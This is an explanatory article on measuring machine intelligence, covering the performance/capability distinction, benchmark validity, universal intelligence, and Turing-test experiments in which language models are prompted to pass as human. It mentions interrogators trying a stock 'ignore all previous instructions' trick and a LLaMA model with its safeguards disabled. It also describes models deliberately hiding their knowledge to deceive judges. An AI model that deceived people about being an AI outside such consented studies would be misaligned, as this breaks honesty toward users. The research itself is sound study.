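# Behavioural and formal measures of general intelligence in machines

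## What it means to measure intelligence in a machine

Attempts to measure machine intelligence are almost as old as the electronic computer. Researchers look for a test or definition that places an artificial system on a scale of general intelligence, where "general" means competence across many kinds of problem, including kinds its builders never had in mind. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from psychology, where Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905, but the human scale cannot be used for machines. An IQ score gives a person's standing among other people. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that no such comparison group would work for machines, because some would outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the spread would shift with every advance in technology.

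The main proposals span seventy years. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested an imitation game, in which a machine tries to convince an interrogator by text that it is human. In the late 1990s a few researchers began to build tests based on algorithmic complexity, which rates a pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as an agent's expected success summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system picks up new skills. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, draws on these older ideas. It places machines on a continuum of intelligence that ends in a theoretical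 ideal, "Universal AI".

The imitation game is a behavioural measure because it considers only what a system does, not how it works inside. Universal intelligence is a formal measure, a mathematical definition that assigns every agent a number. It is also purely behavioural, since Legg and Hutter treat an agent only as a rule that takes everything it has seen so far and returns its next action. The two measures differ in how their results are determined. People can run an imitation game in practice, and the outcome depends partly on the judges. Universal intelligence has an exact value for every agent once a few mathematical conventions are fixed, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

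### The chess engine

A chess engine might beat every human player but be unable to do anything else, such as play draughts or answer a question about the weather. Anyone designing a measure of general intelligence has to decide what score such an engine should get.

It would be odd to give a chess computer a very high intelligence score. Chess is hard for people, but Legg and Hutter observe that a computer can play it largely by brute-force search, and can also handle the memory and arithmetic tasks in some human intelligence tests. They compare Garry Kasparov, the world champion, with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in a match in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

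One could also decline to measure the engine's general intelligence. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, takes up the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's view that testers should evaluate specialised systems on their tasks and reserve the evaluation of broad abilities for more general systems. On that view, the engine's chess rating is enough. This advice is sensible only if testers already know that the engine is specialised. A measure of general intelligence is partly meant to help them find that out, so it has to give reasonable scores to specialised systems too. A low score seems right for the engine, perhaps a little above zero, since it does one difficult thing extremely well. It should rank below a ten-year-old who plays chess poorly but can learn a card game in an evening.

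Human intelligence tests mostly escape this problem because people who do well at verbal reasoning tend to do well at spatial puzzles and pattern completion too. The psychologist Charles Spearman named this positive correlation the g-factor, with g for general intelligence. It lets a tester sample a few tasks and learn something about the rest, which is why the scores predict outcomes such as later success at school. Nothing guarantees a similar correlation among machines, and the chess engine is the clearest counterexample. Good results on a few tasks may still be evidence of wider ability in a machine, but anyone who draws that inference has to argue for it.

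### Performance, capability and disposition

Suppose a tester has three chess engines play ten games each, from ten fixed openings, against a strong program that always gives the same reply to the same position. Engine A searches ahead and plays well from any position. Engine B contains only a table of the moves that A made in its ten games. Engine C is a copy of A that cuts its search short whenever the opponent's rating is below 1500, so that beginners have a chance. All three engines win all ten games, with the same moves.

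Performance is what a system did in the test, and here A, B and C performed identically. Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions. A and C can play chess, but B can only replay ten games and will fail as soon as its opponent makes an unfamiliar move. Disposition is what a system would do in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. A and C have the same capability but different dispositions, because C would play badly against a beginner and A would not. The test recorded only performance, so any claim about capability or disposition is an inference from that record. Trying new openings or weaker opponents would reveal how B and C differ from A, but only by adding more performance to the record.

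Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished performance from capability, which they call competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does, and illustrates the gap with infants. Babies stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they know that things fall. A naive observer might conclude otherwise after watching them drop their toys with no sign of concern about gravity, but poor motor control may be hiding what they know.

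Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which probes whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A child may fail because she does not follow the wording of the question, and a language model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, while still showing the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers.

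Failure does sometimes reflect a missing capability, and researchers can find out by removing other possible obstacles one at a time. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language in case only the vocal tract prevented chimpanzees from talking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language. The chess engine's inability to answer questions about the weather is an easier case, because rewording the question would not help.

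Success can mislead as well, as engine B shows. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what a capability requires beyond success. Their running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries and gets them all right. He may have been lucky, he may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be sorting them by their condition, which happens to line up with authenticity. In a smaller example, a language model is told to output 57 whatever the question, then asked for 23 plus 34. Its answer is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add.

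They propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions, and they devote much of their paper to defining it precisely for machines. Even in rough form, the proposal handles the cases above. Bad lighting can make Kevin fail without removing his ability, and a model that repeats 57 on instruction is not trying to add.

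If the gap between performance and capability were only noise, more testing would close it. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of testing, treats a score as the person's true score plus a random error, and random errors average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems break this assumption. A model's answers shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings that control how it generates text, and any text that came before. A thousand questions whose shared phrasing skews the answers will therefore give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Jo and Wilson conclude that a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) is an inference about capability, and that whoever reports it should state the theory behind the inference. That seems right, and it applies to Turing's interrogators as much as to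 a multiple-choice exam.

Disposition has had less attention. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring it in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, which studies propensities, meaning systematic tendencies such as risk aversion or a bias in favour of one group. They point out that more capability never hurts, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. For example, suppose a system that prefers red must choose the pot with more money in it, and can compare the sums perfectly well. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be much stronger to cause one.

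In their experiments they pushed language models towards one end or the other of several such tendencies. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities together with capabilities predicted it better than either did alone. So dispositions can be measured to some degree, at least where the researchers have induced the tendency themselves and the new tasks involve the same one. Engine C's handicap is harder to measure because it depends on a condition that never arose in the test, and no number of games against strong opponents would reveal it.

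### Construct validity and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who needed it for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence can't be observed directly either. A model that does well on an "intelligence" test with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that without high construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

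A result has external validity if it holds for other tasks, people, times and settings. Reynolds (2026) stresses in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a score covers only the responses in the test, and the same successes usually fit several descriptions. A system that answers a set of legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning, or only at legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. Both descriptions fit the test results, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks the system to research current law.

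Not all writers on AI evaluation separate these two questions. Bean and colleagues and Harding and Sharadin both count a test's resemblance to real use as one part of construct validity. Keeping the questions separate helps because a test can do well on one and badly on the other. A chess rating, for example, measures chess strength well and carries over from one tournament to the next, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

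### Agent, environment and reward

Comparing a chess match with a conversation or an exam requires a common way of describing them. Legg and Hutter take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from feedback. An agent and its environment interact in a repeating loop. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The agent then acts, and the environment responds with a new observation and reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

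They illustrate this with a game that uses two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. The coins and whoever pays out are the environment, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds on average. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two heads wins more often.

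On fair coins, an agent that always guesses one does at least as well as an agent that keeps a tally and changes its guess when the coins look biased, and it doesn't need to learn anything. The difference between them appears only when the coins change, much as a change of rules brings out the difference between Deep Blue and Kasparov. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition based on this idea, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

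A reward lets a tester set a task for an agent without giving it instructions or building in a goal. Instructions require language, which dogs and many machines lack, and a built-in goal would restrict the agent to that one goal. Animal trainers use treats in the same way. The method has a drawback familiar to anyone who tests animals, which is that an agent with a low total reward may have been unable to solve the problem or may never have worked out what the problem was. The tester cannot tell which from the total alone.

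Almost any test fits into the loop. In chess, the observations are board positions, the actions are moves, and the reward comes with a win. In the imitation game, the machine observes the interrogator's questions, acts by typing answers, and could receive a reward whenever the interrogator picks it as the human. The loop does not specify which environments belong in a test of general intelligence or how much each should count, and the proposals differ mostly in those choices.

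Three questions therefore apply to every measure: what it captures, what it omits, and what one can infer from a result. The engine's chess rating captures its playing strength relative to other rated players. It omits performance on every other task, as well as any disposition that the rated games did not bring out. The rating supports a forecast of the engine's results against similar opponents under similar conditions.

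## Turing's imitation game and what counts as passing

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with a game for three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C) in another room must work out which is which. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and questions them in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't help identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can make the same claim.

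Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. On a literal reading, the machine has to pass as a woman. But later in the paper a man plays part B, and in 1952 Turing described the machine's task as pretending to be a man. In his 2004 introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. In the version most researchers now use, the players' sex is irrelevant, and the machine and a human both claim to be the human.

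### Why Turing replaced the question

Turing wanted to avoid arguing about definitions. If the meanings of "machine" and "think" depended on how people ordinarily use the words, a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the game because it posed a closely related question in fairly unambiguous words. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

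Playing by text separates intellectual from physical abilities. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and no more reason to penalise it for its looks than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost any subject but can't demand a practical demonstration. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate in one move, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, giving 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error. He does observe that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, which suggests that making some mistakes might help a machine pass as a man.

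Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that the machine would lose. Copeland therefore reads success in the game as arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. On that reading, a machine's failure is weak evidence about whether it thinks.

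Turing also considered running the experiment with a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. He set the idea aside because he was asking whether any imaginable digital computer could do well in the game, and testing the computers of 1950 could not settle that.

### The forecast and the jury

Turing predicted in the paper that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The machine then running at Manchester had about 165,000 binary digits, or 20 kilobytes.

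Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the 70% figure, which is easy to mistake for a pass mark, belongs to a separate prediction and not to Turing's criterion. A machine that only just fulfilled the prediction would fool interrogators in 30% of its games. It would meet the criterion only if men pretending to be women fooled interrogators no more often than that.

Turing changed the set-up in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury questions the machine. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of them. Each jury judges many times and sometimes faces a real man, so that it cannot safely answer "machine" every time. Turing dropped the human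 rival who answered alongside the machine and the man-woman game that set the standard for passing.

Turing's own work contains no single Turing test. In a doctoral thesis on the game's history, Goncalves (2020) finds several imitation tests between 1948 and 1952 and traces them to Turing's ongoing dispute with Jefferson and others.

### A pass in statistical terms

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used what they describe as the most widely accepted version of the test. The interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then says which one is the human. An interrogator who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine half the time, so a machine passes if interrogators pick it at least 50% of the time.

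This differs slightly from Turing's criterion, which compared the machine with a man playing the same part. If men fooled the interrogator in 35% of games, a machine would need only 35% to pass. Wellyanto and colleagues come closer to Turing's scoring with their "Personal Imitation Game", in which the interrogator tries to tell a particular person from an impersonator. The impersonator is sometimes a language model and sometimes the person's friend, so the friends' success rate can be the standard for the machine.

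The 50% criterion creates a statistical problem because it treats the absence of a difference as a pass. Researchers usually start from the hypothesis that there is no difference and look for data that would be improbable if it were true. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so under a careless reading of the criterion, running fewer games could help a machine pass. In one part of their experiment, Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 interrogators choose between a real person and the language model imitating him. Thirteen chose correctly, giving the model a win rate of 35%. Guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about a quarter of the time, so the researchers could not distinguish it from chance, and they were careful not to claim much for it. If the win rate were still 35% over 200 games, the probability of getting such a result by guessing would be far less than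 one in a thousand, and the machine would clearly fail.

The usual remedy is to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. Suppose researchers accept any win rate above 45% as close enough to even. A machine that wins exactly half its games would then need to play almost 400 before a conventional 95% confidence interval for its win rate lay entirely above 45%.

Interrogators who don't pay attention and choose at random give every machine a 50% win rate, however bad it is and however many games they play. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a control. If interrogators could not tell ELIZA from a human, a 50% win rate for a better system would not be evidence that it seemed human. ELIZA won 23% of its games, significantly less than half, so the interrogators were not all guessing.

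Some of the verdicts may have been coin flips, though. Suppose a share *g* of them were, and attentive interrogators pick the machine with probability *a*. The win rate is then (1 − *g*)*a* + *g*/2. If attentive interrogators never picked ELIZA, its 23% win rate would imply that 46% of the verdicts were coin flips. With that much guessing, a machine that fooled attentive interrogators 30% of the time would score 39%. This is a worst case, because some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA, such as thinking it too rude to be an AI. But a weak control can show only that a test detects large differences, not that it would detect a small one.

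Guessing cannot push a win rate above 50%, so a result significantly above 50% is much safer evidence. Jones and Bergen also tested for this, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 achieved it with a win rate of 73% when they gave it a persona prompt, which told it what kind of person to play. Strictly speaking, such a machine is distinguishable from a human, because reversing all the interrogators' verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. It passes because Turing's criterion counts wrong identifications, and these interrogators could often tell the two witnesses apart but mistook the machine for the human.

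### One witness or two

Many experiments use a simpler two-party game, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect this version to be easier for the machine. The interrogator can compare the witness only with a general idea of how people talk, not with a real person. The interrogator also does not know what share of the witnesses are human, and so may call nearly all of them human.

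Interrogators can be considerably more accurate when they compare the machine directly with a human. Suppose each conversation gives the interrogator an impression of how human the witness is, with independent, normally distributed noise. In the standard model of signal detection, an unbiased interrogator who classifies single witnesses correctly 69% of the time would pick the human out of a pair 76% of the time. A machine that is equally convincing in both games would therefore do worse in the three-party one.

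The unknown share of humans also changes what counts as a pass. In a two-party game, 50% has no special meaning, because interrogators who lean towards "human" will give that verdict more than half the time for humans and machines alike. A machine's rate should be compared with how often interrogators judge real humans to be human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged the language model GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, well below the 66% for human witnesses.

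### What Turing left open

Turing's forecast assumed five minutes of questioning, but his 1950 paper gives experimenters few other details for a protocol. Jones and Bergen note that it leaves open, among other things, whether participants should be laypeople or experts, how much they should know about one another, and what incentives they should have. Each of these choices can change the same machine's win rate.

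The median five-minute game in their study had only eight messages. A longer conversation gives an interrogator time to return to an evasive answer or notice that the witness has contradicted itself. This should lower the win rate of a machine that has such weaknesses, but would not affect a machine without them, even in a two-hour game.

Expert interrogators should also make the game harder for the machine, because they know where machines tend to fail. An expert might tell the witness to ignore all previous instructions and see whether it complies. Turing had an "average interrogator" in mind in 1950 and excluded experts on machines from the jury in 1952, so a machine that fools laypeople but not specialists could still meet his standard. Whether experts can reliably identify the best systems as machines is a separate and arguably more interesting question.

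Incentives affect the human witness as well as the interrogator. In Turing's game the woman tries to help the interrogator, but a bored volunteer who types one-word answers makes the machine seem more human by comparison. Jones and Bergen's participants received course credit or a flat payment, whatever their verdicts. Wellyanto and colleagues instead offered $10 in each round of their human-only games. The interrogator and the genuine person split it if the interrogator was right, and otherwise the impersonator took it all. Paying for success probably makes the humans harder to beat, and a machine impersonator would not need the incentive.

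Common ground between the humans also helps them. Two students at the same university can ask each other about campus slang or where to get lunch. Jones and Bergen partly offset this by giving the models information such as the current psychology courses, but the models still did worse against students than against people recruited online. Enough common ground makes the game trivial. Close friends could identify each other by asking about a past birthday present, so Wellyanto and colleagues made their players discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper.

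### Stricter versions as criteria for general AI

Several people have proposed stricter versions of the game so that passing could serve as a sign of general intelligence. In 1989 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a "total Turing test", in which the candidate has a body and people must be unable to tell it from a human by what it writes or by how it interacts with objects and other people. Harnad's test removes the separation of physical from intellectual abilities, which Turing counted as an advantage of his game. A language model that passes the text version does not qualify as a candidate because it has no body.

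*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that, like Turing's game, lets the judge choose what to test, but doesn't require the machine to impersonate a human. The judge designs a work task without revealing it beforehand, so developers can't tune a system to the test.

The most detailed rules come from a $20,000 bet, with the money going to charity. In *Bet 1* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that "no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test" by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews one computer and three humans by text for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the humans, and all four candidates may invent their life stories.

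To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the humans.

If the judges could not tell the computer from the humans, its ranks would be random, so it would meet the ranking condition more often than not but still fail a good share of the time, as any of the humans would in its place. The general rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, and they leave the detailed procedures to a committee. In September 2025, the forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave the computer an 85% chance of passing.

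Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, also uses Turing tests in its two main questions about the arrival of general AI. The question with the lower bar was first titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and its title now refers to a "weakly general" system. The system has to pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a Turing-test competition that is now defunct, so the exact requirement is open to dispute. Metaculus's administrators have said they interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the question's four conditions because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail.

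In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduced terms that require the "first general AI system" to pass "a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which the participants can also send images and audio files. The judges are told to identify the computer by asking "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the humans. The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if the administrators consider the test well designed. The terms do not specify a win rate or a number of judges.

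Passing a Turing test is not enough to satisfy either question. The weaker one also requires a single system to do well on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one's other tasks include assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, with whatever robotic hardware the system needs.

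## What experiments with human judges have found

Jones and Bergen (2026) write in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that over 75 years of attempts, in the Loebner Prize competition and elsewhere, nobody had built a system that could pass the test. Language models changed this, at first only in the easier two-party version. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players talking to a bot recognised it as one only 60% of the time. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute games. But in three-party games with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

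### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen's 2026 article covers the experiments in their 2025 preprint and adds a longer one. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and sent the first message in each. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine.

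The four machines were ELIZA, which served as the control, and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. All three language models played with a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also supplied recent news and other background that the human players would share. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a persona prompt, which also told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in a pilot and kept the best, so their results show what a machine can do with good instructions rather than typical ones.

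| Win rate of the machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | – |

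Across all 1,023 five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% without it. LLaMa won 56% with the prompt and 38% without it. ELIZA won 23% and GPT-4o 21%. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt is the most reliable, because the model won significantly more than half its games against both groups of judges.

The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. With the persona prompt it won 49 of its 108 games against students, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because that is not significantly below half. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students may well have been able to tell LLaMa from a human more often than chance. By the same criterion, GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt would pass against Prolific workers, with a win rate of 42% over 76 games. Jones and Bergen don't claim a robust pass there, since the students easily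 identified GPT-4.5 with the same prompt.

Every machine did worse against the students than against the Prolific workers, and the questions each group asked don't seem to explain the difference. Students asked more about logic and mathematics, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared, which fits the idea that students had more in common with the human witness. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect on accuracy in either group.

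Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. It included 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, with a median of 44 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which was borderline significantly above half. LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

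The extra time evidently didn't let interrogators identify the human reliably. It may have helped a little, because LLaMa's win rate against Prolific workers was nine percentage points lower than in the short games, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The students, who were better interrogators, did not take part in the 15-minute experiment, so nobody knows how LLaMa, which won slightly less than half of its short games against them, would have done with ten more minutes of their questions.

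### What the interrogators went by

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about things like the witness's job or day in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, including questions about current events, in only 12%.

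The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts follow the same pattern. The most common concerned writing style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept dodging questions. Many interrogators could offer only a gut feeling.

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot abandon its instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been the more skilful interrogators. Asking about the weather or human experiences helped least. Jones and Bergen suggest that experiences such as falling in love are easy for a language model to imitate because its training data contain so much writing about them.

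A witness's ignorance was one of the best signs that the witness was human. One interrogator explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass as human, a modern language model has to hide that it can answer far more questions than almost anyone it plays against, whereas a machine of Turing's day would have struggled to answer enough of them.

People have attributed human qualities to ELIZA, a simple program, since the 1960s. Critics of Turing's game argue that this tendency, known as the ELIZA effect, makes people poor judges of machines. Jones and Bergen accept that their data partly confirm this worry, because ELIZA fooled interrogators about as often as GPT-4o did. Some of those interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive, but many explained that they chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. For example, it seemed sarcastic, whereas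 they were used to polite, helpful chatbots.

Expectations about AI can also be out of date. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish and predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because language models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Thirty-six people completed the test, each playing interrogator and witness at the same time. After each question, the interrogator saw both answers, guessed which came from the human and gave a reason. There was no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes, though the median interrogator asked only five questions. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count as either.

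Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, but it is weak evidence that Finns cannot tell the machine from a person. With the uncertain verdicts left out, the 95% confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%, and the experiment had no control like ELIZA. The interrogators' reasons are more informative. In 23 of the 178 assessments, the interrogator took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The colloquial answer had usually come from the machine, so only 2 of the 23 verdicts were correct and 15 were wrong. The other 6 were too uncertain to count. In earlier games between people, where an outsider tried to pass as a member of a group, language had been the most reliable clue. Here it misled the interrogators because they underestimated how well the model could write casually.

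### The persona prompt

GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona prompt as without it, so one might reasonably suspect that its success came mostly from slang and lower-case letters. Jones and Bergen have good answers to the complaint that the prompt is cheating. They reply that every program needs instructions of some sort. ELIZA follows rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would lose simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, and this would hardly change what the result means.

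Jones and Bergen have another reply to the complaint that the machine wins by superficial means. In a three-party game, the machine competes with a real person every time, so to win more than half its games it must seem more human than most of those people. They conclude that models may fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed by stylistic tricks alone.

When both witnesses are fluent and sensible, style can decide which one an interrogator judges to be human, and style was the reason interrogators gave most often. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it any better at reasoning. But Jones and Bergen are probably right that slang would not be enough for a machine that couldn't hold a conversation. They could have tested this by giving a much weaker program the same slang.

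Unlike GPT-4.5, the human witnesses were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have done as well as the model if they had been.

The minimal prompt stated the goal clearly, and the models still lost. This raises a separate question of whether a machine can work out how to seem human or can only carry out someone else's plan. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

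The Finnish experiment suggests that newer models can work out how to pass as human. Segersven and Henttonen described their test to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who wants to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. This person should write briefly, leave some sentences incomplete, forget details, dodge the occasional question and avoid lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This may have removed a useful clue, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much it mattered. It is also unclear whether the model succeeded because it was newer or because the researchers asked it to plan its performance in advance.

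### Humanlikeness and performance

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. It measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how poorly it fits their idea of an AI. A machine can therefore seem more human than real people, who don't always fit that idea of a human. The same machine could also do better or worse as people's ideas about AI change.

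If imitation is a separate quality, it should be possible to be good at a task but bad at doing it the way a person would. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues looked for this in six tasks in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* Three tasks mainly involved language (captioning an image, responding to a word with an associated word, and holding a conversation) and three mainly involved vision (naming the dominant colour of an image, listing objects in it, and moving one's gaze across it). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and had to say whether it came from a human or a machine.

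Zhang and colleagues measure imitation by averaging two numbers, the share of human answers that judges call human and the share of machine answers that they call machine. A score of 0.5 means judges do no better than guessing, and 1 means they are always right. Human judges scored 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations. The same calculation gives 0.58 for colours, 0.58 for objects and just under 0.57 for eye movements. The judges usually caught the deliberately bad answers that the researchers had mixed in, such as a caption made of one repeated word, so they were not simply answering at random. For eye movements, however, they caught only the most obvious anomalies.

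Zhang and colleagues report that how well a model imitated people barely correlated with its standard performance scores. They compared the two directly on image captioning, where standard scores such as BLEU and CIDEr rate a machine's caption by its similarity to captions people wrote. A model called GIT had a higher captioning score than another called BLIP, but judges found BLIP's captions harder to tell from a human's. Large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT imitated people no better than some older models built only for captioning. The comparison covered nine models and one task, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about imitation and performance.

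The underlying point does not depend on the correlation, however. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a mostly hidden dog that people mistake for a wolf. A machine that also sees a wolf is wrong but imitates people well, while one that correctly sees a dog would reveal that it is a machine.

Most of these judges could not ask questions, which makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party game with the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the interrogators were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines. A closely related model had been one of the better imitators when judges only read finished conversations. In the live game, the model's replies sometimes revealed that it was an AI and could not discuss a subject. A follow-up with 28 judges and 188 games used a LLaMA model with its safeguards disabled. The judges then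 made some mistakes, but fewer as the conversation grew longer.

### Voices, acquaintances and rock climbers

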